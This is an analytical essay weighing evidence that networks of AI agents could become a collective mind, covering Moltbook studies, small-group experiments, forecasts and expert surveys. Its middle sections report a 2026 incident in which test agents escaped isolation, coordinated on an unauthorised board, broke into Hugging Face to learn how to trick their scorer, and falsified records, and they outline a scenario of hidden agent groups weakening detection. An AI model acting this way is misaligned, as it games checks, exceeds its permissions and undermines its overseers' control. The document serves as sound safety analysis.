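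Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours, and afterwards owners had to log their agents in again, which happened to provide a check on the timing measure. Among the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, as one would expect if agents with irregular timing have attentive owners. Two other checks did not support the measure, because neither promotional language nor the features of an owner's Twitter account were significantly associated with timing. Li concludes that the three measures capture different kinds of human involvement. That is possible, but it means the support for the timing measure comes mainly from the shutdown.

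The measure probably misses many autonomous agents. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and has a fixed chance q of posting each time. Its score is √(1 − q). If it posts on nine wake-ups out of ten, it scores 0.32, but if it posts on one in ten, it scores 0.95, and Li's method puts it in the uncertain middle group. Only an agent that posts on more than three-quarters of its wake-ups would count as autonomous. However, this formula never gives a score above 1, so something else must explain the 54.8% of agents that scored higher. Human intervention is the obvious candidate, though outages and changed settings would also make an agent's posting irregular.

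Li also looked for the origin of six things that had gone viral, including the consciousness claims, the religion and the manifestos. Four traced to accounts with signs of human involvement, one came from the site's own design, and one was mixed. None clearly began with an autonomous agent. But if all six had started with agents drawn at random from Li's sample, the chance that none would be autonomous is 0.847^6, or about 37%, so the result doesn't show that people were especially likely to start these episodes. Still, supporters of a liftoff can't point to any of the six as clearly the agents' own work.

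An agent that posts without prompting still has an owner who set it up. The owner can write a file that describes the agent's personality, and if the file describes a prophet, the agent is likely to post sermons.

### Statistics that look human

De Marzo and colleagues compared Moltbook with human sites and found many of the same patterns. A few posts attract an enormous amount of discussion, while most attract little. A post ten hours old receives new comments at roughly a tenth of the rate of a post one hour old, a pattern researchers had earlier found on Twitter.

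Moltbook differed from Reddit in one pattern, the relationship between comments and upvotes. A Reddit discussion with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes, while on Moltbook it has only about six times as many. De Marzo and colleagues found that downvotes, the author's standing and the age of the post did not explain the difference, and they don't yet know what does.

These similarities are poor evidence that the agents formed a society. Holtz studied Moltbook's first three and a half days, when 6,159 agents wrote 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments. If two agents are linked whenever one replies to the other, over 97% of the agents belong to a single connected cluster, and the average distance between two of them is less than three steps. Any random network with enough links has a giant cluster like this. Moltbook had one even though 93.5% of comments received no reply.

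Holtz points out that a site can look social when many agents are only reacting separately to the same popular posts. A feed that shows popular posts to more readers also makes those posts more popular, whether those readers are people or AI agents. The human-looking curves are about equally likely whether the agents are socializing or reacting separately, so they are little evidence for either explanation. The text looked less human. About a third of all messages were exact copies of others, and seven templates, including an advertisement for a cryptocurrency, made up 16% of messages.

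### Whether the agents influenced one another

For a network to think as a unit, its members must at least change one another's behaviour. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested for this by converting each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measuring how far an agent's writing shifted after it received votes or talked to other agents.

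It barely shifted, a result Li and colleagues call "interaction without influence". The site's average content settled quickly and stayed nearly the same from day to day, but individual posts remained very different from one another. No agent kept a leading position for long. The agents had no shared memory of who mattered on the site, and relied on made-up references to influential figures. Li and colleagues conclude that large numbers and frequent contact are not enough to make agents adapt to a society.

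Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *MoltNet*, which analyzes about a million posts and three million comments by 148,335 agents in the site's first month. They report that agents respond strongly to social rewards. For each agent, they calculated the share of its posts that came after its most upvoted one. If an agent wrote ten posts and the third was its most popular, the share is 70%. They count any share above 50% as a sign that approval made the agent post more.

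But an agent that posted at a steady rate and ignored its votes would also score 70% if its early posts happened to do best. That could easily happen on a site whose audience peaked around its launch. A better test would give extra votes to the posts of randomly chosen agents and compare those agents with the rest.

Feng and colleagues also found that agents drifted away from their stated personalities after a popular post, though their writing had shown little of those personalities to begin with. The average similarity score between an agent's description and its writing was 0.509 on the first day and 0.476 after a week. Writing paired with a randomly chosen agent's description typically scored 0.491.

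Feng and colleagues' best evidence of a common norm comes from a flood of automated posts for trading tokens. On February 9, agents published 356,389 of these, 96% of that day's posts. The researchers found 886 posts elsewhere on the site that discussed the flood, and 305 of them complained about it, some in communities it had never reached. These complaints were at least reactions to a real event on Moltbook. But human forums contain many complaints about spam, and a language model trained on them could produce one without belonging to any community. Complaining also doesn't enforce a rule unless the offenders change what they do.

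The two research groups therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Feng and colleagues mostly show that agents reacted to what was in front of them, while Li and colleagues looked for lasting changes and found hardly any. Ning Li's results are consistent with that lack of lasting change. The features of an opening post faded quickly in the replies. By his figures, about 9% would remain after two levels of reply if a person had seeded the thread, and about 15% if an agent had.

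Li and colleagues assume that no people take part in the interaction. If people controlled many of the accounts, some of the stubbornness they measured came from the owners. For example, a script that advertises a cryptocurrency ignores criticism because its owner wrote it that way, so its behaviour is not evidence of whether an independent agent would learn from others.

### One file and thousands of agents

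*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) gives the most convincing explanation of what drove activity on the network. It covers 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the first 40 days. More than 91% of authors never returned to their own threads. Agents returned one another's attention in only 3.3% of cases, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. Nearly two-thirds of comments had no argumentative connection to the post above them, and 97.9% of agents never posted in a community that matched their own description.

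Zerhoudi and colleagues then compared archived copies of the instructions that Moltbook gives its agents. Once an owner installs Moltbook, the agent regularly downloads and follows a checklist that tells it to look at the feed and perhaps comment or post. Moltbook's operators changed the instructions six times during the study. New limits on posting had immediate effects, and a redesigned checklist on March 1 halved the number of daily posts. Advice such as "upvote good posts" had almost no effect until the operators made it a step in the checklist.

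Tens of thousands of agents changed their behaviour on the same day because each had read the same checklist file. To an outside observer who didn't know about the file, the change would have looked like coordination, or even like a decision by the network as a whole.

Some of the studies' figures conflict because the site changed and the researchers selected different parts of it. Holtz found that about 95% of posts received a comment, while Feng and colleagues found that about 66% received none. Holtz's data end before the surge in token posts, which make up more than half of Feng and colleagues' collection. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that in 85.6% of conversations no reply received a reply. De Marzo and colleagues give only 13.2%, because they counted only discussions with at least 25 comments. Even in those discussions, the longest chain was typically three comments deep.

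The researchers also disagree about what the agents could remember. Li and colleagues list memory among the agents' features, whereas Zerhoudi and colleagues describe agents that kept no memory from one session to the next. If Zerhoudi and colleagues are right, the lack of adaptation is unsurprising, and agents with better memories might behave differently. Moltbook shows that connecting very many agents isn't enough to create a collective mind, but it doesn't show what better-equipped agents would do.

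Emergence is hard to establish from observation alone. Suppose a hundred agents on a public site all start writing about the same new religion. Their owners may have told them to, or the site's instructions may have changed. The agents may also run on similar models, which learned about religions from the same human writing and respond to a prompt in similar ways. There is reason to credit the interaction between agents only if none of these explains the behaviour. Nobody can remove the other causes on a public site, so researchers need experiments in which they control the owners, the instructions and the models.

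### Experiments with small groups

Several experiments have found that groups of agents do things their members would not do alone. *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single language model is mostly static, but that populations of them can adapt, coordinate and form norms. It cites an experiment that Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues published in 2025. A program repeatedly paired agents at random and had each pick a name from the same list. Both scored points if they picked the same one. The agents saw only their own recent rounds, yet whole groups settled on one name. Some groups also favoured particular names even though their members had shown no preference when tested individually.

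The group developed a bias that the experimenters could not find in its members, so testing each agent separately would have missed it. This is real emergence in a modest sense, but the experimenters supplied the task and the points, and the group got better only at agreeing on a name.

Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford had earlier placed 25 agents in a simulated town. They gave one agent the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. The agents passed on invitations, and several turned up at the right time and place. Zerhoudi and colleagues contrast this with Moltbook because the Stanford agents had memories, goals and a social setting designed for them. The comparison suggests that a useful group needs these features as well as many members.

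In *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks*, Auber (2026) gave a group of AI agents no particular goal. Each agent controlled a small square of a shared canvas and could see the whole canvas. Auber asked them to observe what was happening and do something together. He had run the same game with people since the 1980s, and the players often produced shared patterns that nobody had planned.

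The first group had 25 agents. Each filled its own square with an elaborate design and a sophisticated explanation, and the canvas as a whole was an incoherent collage. Auber suggests that people simplify because they can't keep a complicated picture in mind, while a language model can describe almost any amount of detail and so doesn't need to converge with its neighbours.

Coherence appeared in the second phase, when Auber added constraints. An agent had to describe the whole canvas within a word limit or else copy a neighbour. The designs became simpler and spread from square to square. This is unsurprising, since the instructions told struggling agents to copy. The second phase also used nine agents instead of 25, which may have helped.

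The third phase was more interesting. A separate observer agent scored the canvas for unexpectedness:

U = C_w − C_d

C_w is how complex the picture was to produce, and C_d is how complex it is to describe. A face scores highly because few arrangements of pixels make a face, but a single word describes one. The drawing agents received this score and tried to raise it. They extended an eye into a face, and turned an oval and a cat-like shape into a cat drinking milk. The cat picture required contributions from several agents, none of which had been told to draw a cat, as well as a central observer and a target, both of which Auber had supplied.

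In the last phase, the agents also predicted how the canvas would change, and everyone could see a ranking of the best predictors. Leaders and followers appeared, though the leaders changed whenever a new pattern took over. Auber acknowledges that the ranking may have created this hierarchy, but some agents had already attracted more imitators in the second phase. The sessions involved 9 to 25 agents and lasted about an hour, and Auber presents them as an exploration rather than proof. They measured how well a picture holds together and did not test whether a group can solve problems that its members can't.

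### The attack on Hugging Face

The best evidence on that question comes from an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure their full ability. Tens of thousands of agents worked on separate tasks, and OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. Some tasks were impossible by mistake.

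On the evening of July 8, an agent with an impossible task set up an unauthorised message board. More than 50 other agents found it within a few hours. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 of the agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, which did not pay them but had the right to remove confidential information from their report.

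The agents had already worked out how to produce answers without doing their tasks properly, but they assumed that the automatic scorer would also read the record of their work and reject answers obtained that way. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked in order to trick it. Cotra had expected to find that the agents were after the answers to their tasks, and later wrote that she had been wrong. Claims about what the agents assumed or aimed at come from the reasoning that the models wrote out as they worked.

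The agents on the board were somewhat organised. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents that received them often passed parts on to others. The agents adopted words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with one another's work, though they sometimes clashed. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would give the rest useful information. Others recruited agents for these experiments, occasionally putting considerable pressure on them.

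Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that one agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even over a long run. This is an expert opinion, since there was no comparison group to measure against. It is plausible even without a collective mind. Suppose each of 700 agents has a 1% chance of finding a particular weakness. The chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.99^700, or 99.9%, and that agent can then tell all the others in a single message. Many attempts and a shared notice board are enough to make a group much more capable than its members. The division of labour and the risky experiments also helped, because they let the group learn things no agent could have learned without giving up its own score.

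The agents were also trying to defeat a check that the scorer did not perform. Hundreds of them spent days on the problem, and sharing information spread this basic error along with their discoveries. Copies of the same model are also likely to make the same mistakes. By the morning of July 12, many agents' runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators that the investigators identified, and the attack lost momentum.

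In its August technical report, OpenAI described its models' actions as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the tests. Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* reports that OpenAI also admitted training the research model, which carried out most of the actions, to be unusually persistent and to collaborate more with other agents. The company said it had noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the internet, and conceded that it could have responded sooner to early signals.

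OpenAI at first understood the episode mainly as a security problem, according to its page *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, which it updated in September. Like the technical report, the page attributes the intrusion to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

### Negligence or a warning

Cotra, who has long written about the risk of AI takeover, was alarmed by the attack. Her personal essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), which doesn't represent METR's views, compares it with the cheating that companies had reported six months earlier. Those cases typically involved one agent that altered a test or opened a file of answers, while the attack involved more than a thousand agents, projects that outlasted any single agent's run, sacrifices for the group, and attempts to falsify records. Compared with the earlier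 cases, she writes, the attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

Cotra expects that within six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of themselves running on an AI company's computers. Such a group could weaken the systems meant to detect it and draw in newer, more capable models as the company built them. Meanwhile, the company would hand more of its work to its agents, until the hidden group controlled AI development. By then, governments and armies might depend on the same AI systems. The agents in July made little effort to hide from people, but Cotra thinks they easily could have if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of a scorer. The next group might therefore give less warning.

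Other experts think people are blaming the machines for human failures. In Business Standard's *Worries about AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenario* (2026), Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, argues that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do". He calls the security "extremely lax" and says the agents communicated because training had rewarded them for it. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne, sees negligence rather than a super-capable AI going rogue. His view carries some extra weight because he sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council and might be expected to go easy on the company.

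Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, made a similar objection in July, in WTOP News' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026). He said that people had decided to switch off the safeguards and that the system had followed the instructions in its prompt. He was right about the safeguards, but his claim about the prompt is hard to reconcile with what the investigators later found. Nobody had instructed the agents to attack Hugging Face, and the agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

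Misra's explanation fits the evidence better. OpenAI trained the main model to cooperate, and a model rewarded for cooperating through permitted channels may well cooperate through forbidden ones too. Whether this caused the attack is unknown. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to find out whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour or it appeared unexpectedly. Wijk and colleagues also can't determine whether security was lax, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards.

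The two readings can both be true, since poor security explains how the agents got out and training may explain why they tried. Neither explanation requires a machine that woke up. Cotra's argument doesn't require one either, and she doesn't claim that one did. Persistence and cooperation are useful in a product, so companies will keep training for them. If those qualities led to this attack, more of them could lead to a worse one. The negligence raises the same worry, because OpenAI had seen early signs in May and the attack still happened in July.

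Cotra's weakest claim is the 50% figure. There is no scale for measuring progress from cheating on a test to taking over the world, so nobody can check whether the attack was halfway there. Her later steps also require much more than a break-in, because the hidden group would have to survive for months, recruit newer models and escape notice while a company increasingly relied on it. Greenblatt reports that the agents in July only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. About 7% of the records the investigators examined contained falsified entries, but the ones they saw were small tests that were easy to notice.

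Whether people could still switch off such a group depends largely on where it runs. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with technological risk, worries that agents could rent or hack computers elsewhere, so that the original company could no longer stop them. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, replies that today's most capable models need huge data centres and that few places could host them. This is a good reason to doubt a sudden spread across the internet, which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested could be close. The need for huge data centres offers less protection in Cotra's scenario, where the agents stay inside the company's own.

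### How the cases compare with the story

The Hugging Face attack comes closest to the awakening story on the claim that nobody intended the outcome. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, and no person set up the message board or planned the break-in. But people had trained the models to be capable, given every agent a task and supplied the computers. The attack therefore fits the weak reading of the claim, in which builders get far more than they planned. Nothing on Moltbook or the message board fits the strong reading, in which nobody was trying to build a mind.

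The attack also offers some support for the claim that abilities can arise from a network, since the agents did together what each probably could not have done alone. But those abilities were limited to hacking and deceiving one scorer, while even patchwork AGI would have to succeed across a wide range of subjects. Moltbook had about a hundred times as many active agents at its peak, and no study found a comparable gain there. The board's members ran on highly capable models and shared a concrete problem, which seems to have mattered more than the number of connections.

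Cooperation spread abruptly. The board went from one agent to more than 50 in a few hours, and over 90% of the agents active on it during the attack quickly joined in. But the number of agents working together does not measure intelligence, and their underlying models were no more intelligent on July 11 than on July 8. The cooperation also had precedents, because agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May.

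Of these cases, the agents' willingness to sacrifice their own scores comes closest to a group having an aim of its own. But it served a purpose that came from the tests, getting a passing score on tasks that many of the agents could not complete honestly. Wijk and colleagues report no aim unrelated to those tasks and no sign that the group was good at unfamiliar kinds of problems, so the attack doesn't show a new general mind.

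Agents on Moltbook posted manifestos about destroying or digitising humanity, probably because people had prompted them to, but did not act on them. To pass a test, the agents in July broke into the systems of Hugging Face and of OpenAI itself and downloaded private code.

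## Dated forecasts and expert surveys

In 1993, Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had already pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like that for thirty years, and a forecast of "within thirty years" never fails if people keep renewing it. So Vinge also gave calendar dates, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

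### Vinge's window

Vinge was right to doubt that superhuman machines would arrive before 2005, but so was everyone who expected them much later or never, so he deserves little credit. His other date, 2030, is still four years away.

The years that have passed without a superhuman mind are already some evidence against Vinge's window. He didn't say how surprised he would be if it turned out wrong, but suppose he gave the window a 90% chance, spread evenly over its 26 years, and put 5% on either side. Once 2005 arrived without a superhuman mind, his confidence in the window should have been about 95%. If none has appeared by the end of 2026, the four remaining years will hold only 14 of the original 90 percentage points, compared with 5 for "later or never", so his confidence should be about 73%. This is the quiet-years calculation with a deadline added. It ignores the rapid progress of AI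 models over the same period, which is evidence in the other direction and probably stronger.

Vinge was less precise about the event than about the dates. On one of his four routes, people work so closely with computers that they "may reasonably be considered superhumanly intelligent". That might describe a mathematician who spends all day working with a current AI model, though a stricter judge would wait for the runaway progress that Vinge expected to follow. He named no test, so people may still disagree in 2031 about whether he was right.

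The window also covers all four routes, so the forecast's success would support the network route only if a network became superintelligent. If a company trains a superintelligent model in 2029, Vinge's forecast comes true, but the case for a waking network is no stronger. If 2030 ends without superhuman intelligence of any kind, the forecast has failed for all four routes, which would count against the network route.

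### The hardware sign

Vinge also considered what people would notice if the singularity was not coming. He described a 1992 workshop where most participants thought hardware as powerful as a human brain was ten to forty years away. A minority suspected that single nerve cells compute far more than generally believed, which could leave the computers of the day ten billion times too weak. In that case, Vinge wrote, hardware performance would start to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work needed for further improvements, and although some machines would be very powerful, nothing would ever "wake up".

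On a fair reading, Vinge's sign of failure did not appear, although one important curve flattened almost on schedule. Processor clock speeds rose steeply through the 1990s, then stalled around 2004 at three to four billion cycles a second. The main cause was heat, not a failure to automate design. Chip makers put several processors side by side instead, and total performance kept rising. The fastest supercomputer did about 36 trillion calculations a second in 2002 and 1.1 quintillion in 2022, roughly 30,000 times as many. Software now does much of the chip layout, since chips have far too many transistors for anyone to place by hand.

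Continued growth is modest evidence in his favour. Suppose growth had a 50% chance of levelling off if superhuman intelligence was out of reach and a 5% chance if it was not. The likelihood ratio for continued growth is then 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. This ratio applies to all three routes that depend on computers, so it can't favour the network over a company's AI model.

Vinge also listed signs that a superhuman mind was approaching. He expected machines to take over increasingly high-level jobs and radical ideas to become commonplace ever faster. These are poor tests, because ordinary automation and the Web would produce much the same effects even if no superhuman mind were coming.

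### Kurzweil's two dates

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 computers would pass the Turing test, conversing as convincingly as a person, and that the singularity would come in 2045. He repeated both dates in his 2024 sequel.

The 2029 forecast is unusually easy to check because Kurzweil bet on it. In 2002 he and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor staked $20,000. Under their agreed rules, three judges question the computer and three human rivals for two hours each, so a chatbot that fools strangers for five minutes would not settle the bet.

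The 2045 date is harder to score because Kurzweil described the singularity as a "profound and disruptive transformation in human capability", and people could reasonably disagree about whether one had occurred. He also wrote that by then $1,000 would buy a billion times the computing power of all the human brains alive in 2005. Economists could check that price, but computing power can become very cheap without transforming human capability.

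Kurzweil's earlier dates have a mixed record. He estimated that imitating a brain takes 10^16 calculations a second and expected a supercomputer to reach that by 2010. A Japanese machine did so in 2011. He thought $1,000 would buy the same power by around 2020, but a good graphics card that year cost about $700 and did roughly 3 × 10^13 ordinary calculations a second, so the price was more than two hundred times too high. Counting the lower-precision arithmetic that AI models can use narrows the gap but doesn't close it. He also expected brain scans to yield an effective model of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, which hasn't happened. Companies trained models on text instead. Kurzweil may therefore be right about 2029 for the wrong reason, which would make his success weak evidence for his other dates.

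Kurzweil's and Vinge's forecasts differ more than their shared vocabulary suggests. A first superhuman mind in 2040 would be consistent with Kurzweil's forecast but would refute Vinge's. Kurzweil also left sixteen years between human-level AI and the singularity, and expected the technology for mind uploading by 2040, for people who wanted it. He forecast a long, gradual rise, so citing 2045 as the date of a sudden awakening misreads him.

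### Amodei's six to twelve months

After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, Dario Amodei made a forecast with a much closer deadline. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he imagined a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in the attack but more capable. He worried that within six to twelve months these agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" through a botnet, a group of hijacked computers under common control. He added that this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, dates the essay to September 12, so his six-to-twelve-month window runs from March 12 to September 12, 2027.

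Amodei describes what a swarm could do and calls it a worry, so if September 2027 passes without a takeover, he can fairly reply that he never predicted one. He also wrote the essay to persuade companies to slow down, so the lack of a takeover might mean that they listened. A better test would put the best available agents in a sealed copy of a large, varied network and see whether they can seize it and hold it against defenders. If they still fail badly in September 2027, his worry was wrong, at least about the date.

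Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify told Sabin that somebody would first have to define a takeover (*Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, 2026). She considers taking over the whole internet nearly impossible because it runs on so many different networks and technologies. In 2009 the Conficker worm infected about ten million computers, and nobody said it had taken over the internet. A botnet of that size would be about 0.05% of the perhaps 20 billion devices connected today. Amodei doesn't say whether the threshold for a takeover is 1% of devices, half of them, or some other share.

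Rahul Madduluri of the security firm Doppel told Sabin that agents could do global damage by compromising only a few widely used software providers. Business Standard cites the faulty software update of 2024, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals without any attack. So Amodei could be right about the financial damage even if he is wrong about the internet. But Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, pointed out that an ordinary botnet costs its owner almost nothing to run, while a swarm of agents needs AI models and computing power. A company can cut off access to its own models, and attackers who use freely available ones still have to pay for computing. That limit holds only if agents can't steal computing power, which for the best models they would have to take from large data centres.

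If the agents in Amodei's scenario succeeded, they would capture the internet, but it would not become a mind. The scenario also differs from the story in that companies trained the agents, and Amodei measures the harm in dollars rather than in extinction or uploaded people. The two are similar in that nobody would have intended the outcome, which in Amodei's scenario is a botnet.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has forecast an intelligence explosion in 2027. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the group's November 2026 update, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". "After All" refers to the group's scenario *AI 2027*, which had pictured an intelligence explosion in that year before the group's forecasters moved to later dates. This forecast, too, is about AI that companies build, and it can be scored at the end of 2027.

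### What researchers expect after human-level AI

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers directly how sudden advances in AI might be. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares the answers from 2016, 2022 and 2023. All the questions start from the arrival of "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

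Some researchers judged how likely this argument was to be broadly correct: if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself, and within less than five years this loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster. Other researchers estimated how soon progress would speed up dramatically, or how soon AI would be vastly better than people at all professions. The table gives the median answers, with the number of respondents in brackets.

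| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response rate for the whole survey | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| The explosion argument is broadly correct | 41–60% (232) | 41–60% (386) | 41–60% (299) |
| Explosive progress within 2 years | 20% (225) | 20% (339) | 20% (298) |
| Explosive progress within 30 years | 80% (225) | 80% (339) | 80% (297) |
| AI vastly better than people within 2 years | 10% (213) | 10% (371) | 10% (281) |
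| AI vastly better than people within 30 years | 50% (214) | 60% (371) | 60% (282) |

Opinions varied widely around the median. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in 2016, 29% of researchers thought the argument likely or quite likely to be correct, 21% gave it about even odds, and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

These answers give the awakening story little support. An overnight jump to vast superiority would also count as a jump within two years, so a researcher who gives the two-year version a 10% chance can't consistently give the overnight version more. The researchers were also starting from machines that already do every task better than people, a far more advanced starting point than a network with no mind. But 10% is far too high to call a rapid takeoff a fringe idea.

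About 85% of the researchers invited in 2023 didn't reply, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject. Grace and colleagues kept the invitations vague to limit this, and found no sign of a large bias where they checked. The answers may be stable because researchers have settled views about takeoff, or because people who have never thought much about it reach for round numbers such as 10%, 20% and 80%.

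### Surveys that ask only when

Two researchers may both expect human-level AI in 2042, even if one thinks superintelligence will follow within a week and the other within a century. A survey that asks only for the date of human-level AI would record the same answer for both. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that in October 2026 the news site Cybernews found that 22.3% of 103 AI researchers thought AGI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. This small poll is some evidence of how researchers use the word "AGI", but not of how quickly superintelligence would follow.

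In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked experts when high-level machine intelligence would arrive and how soon superintelligence would follow. Their report, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), gives an even chance of high-level machine intelligence at around 2040 to 2050. The median respondent gave superintelligence a 10% chance of following within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. AI Impacts later found similar probabilities for this second step when it surveyed different people.

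Answers about dates also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, and of being able to automate every occupation by 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together.

### How good the forecasters have been

The twentieth century ended without the ultraintelligent machine Good had forecast, and many other early forecasts of AI were also too optimistic. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts'. Katja Grace later found that this comparison depended on a misread spreadsheet column, and they agreed. The clustering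 is therefore a better reason to be cautious about such forecasts than the comparison between experts and non-experts.

Recent surveys don't fit the old pattern of researchers always expecting human-level AI in 25 years. In the AI Impacts surveys, the expected date has become earlier instead of moving a year later every year. It was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a date of 2042 from the fourth survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The expected wait fell from 45 years in the 2016 survey to 18 in the 2024 one. Only 10% of the researchers replied to the 2024 survey, and those from the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

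Experts have recently tended to underestimate AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI experts gave it an 8.6% chance, and generalists with excellent forecasting records gave it 2.3%. Two companies' systems reached that standard in July 2025. One case proves little, but in 2026 the institute said that recent test results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress. Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, reports that a Stanford panel similarly found that few people predicted, even five years ago, where AI would be today.

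It would be reasonable to move the experts' dates forward for this reason. Their estimates of how sudden a takeoff would be are harder to correct. Nobody has yet seen what follows human-level AI, so researchers have had no chance to learn from their errors as weather forecasters do.

### The missing question

None of the survey results described here gives a probability that a network will become superintelligent without anyone intending it. The closest AI Impacts question was about systems that people build, specifically the most advanced AI systems of 2043. Of the researchers who answered, 82.3% thought it likely or very likely that some of these systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals.

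The 2025 study in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the 272 experts rated 24 categories of risk. It also quotes one expert who worried about agents spread across several continents and wrote that if 100 or 200 of them were linked together, "no one would know what was going on". The comment is about networks that are hard to audit and doesn't predict that they will wake up.

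Surveys could easily add the missing question about a waking network, but the answers might be of little use. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI. Their estimates were much lower when the question included examples of very unlikely events, and answers to different wordings differed by a factor of nearly a million. AI researchers are more used to probabilities and might do better. Even so, their estimate for a waking network might drop from 1% to one in a million if the question first mentioned the odds of being struck by lightning.
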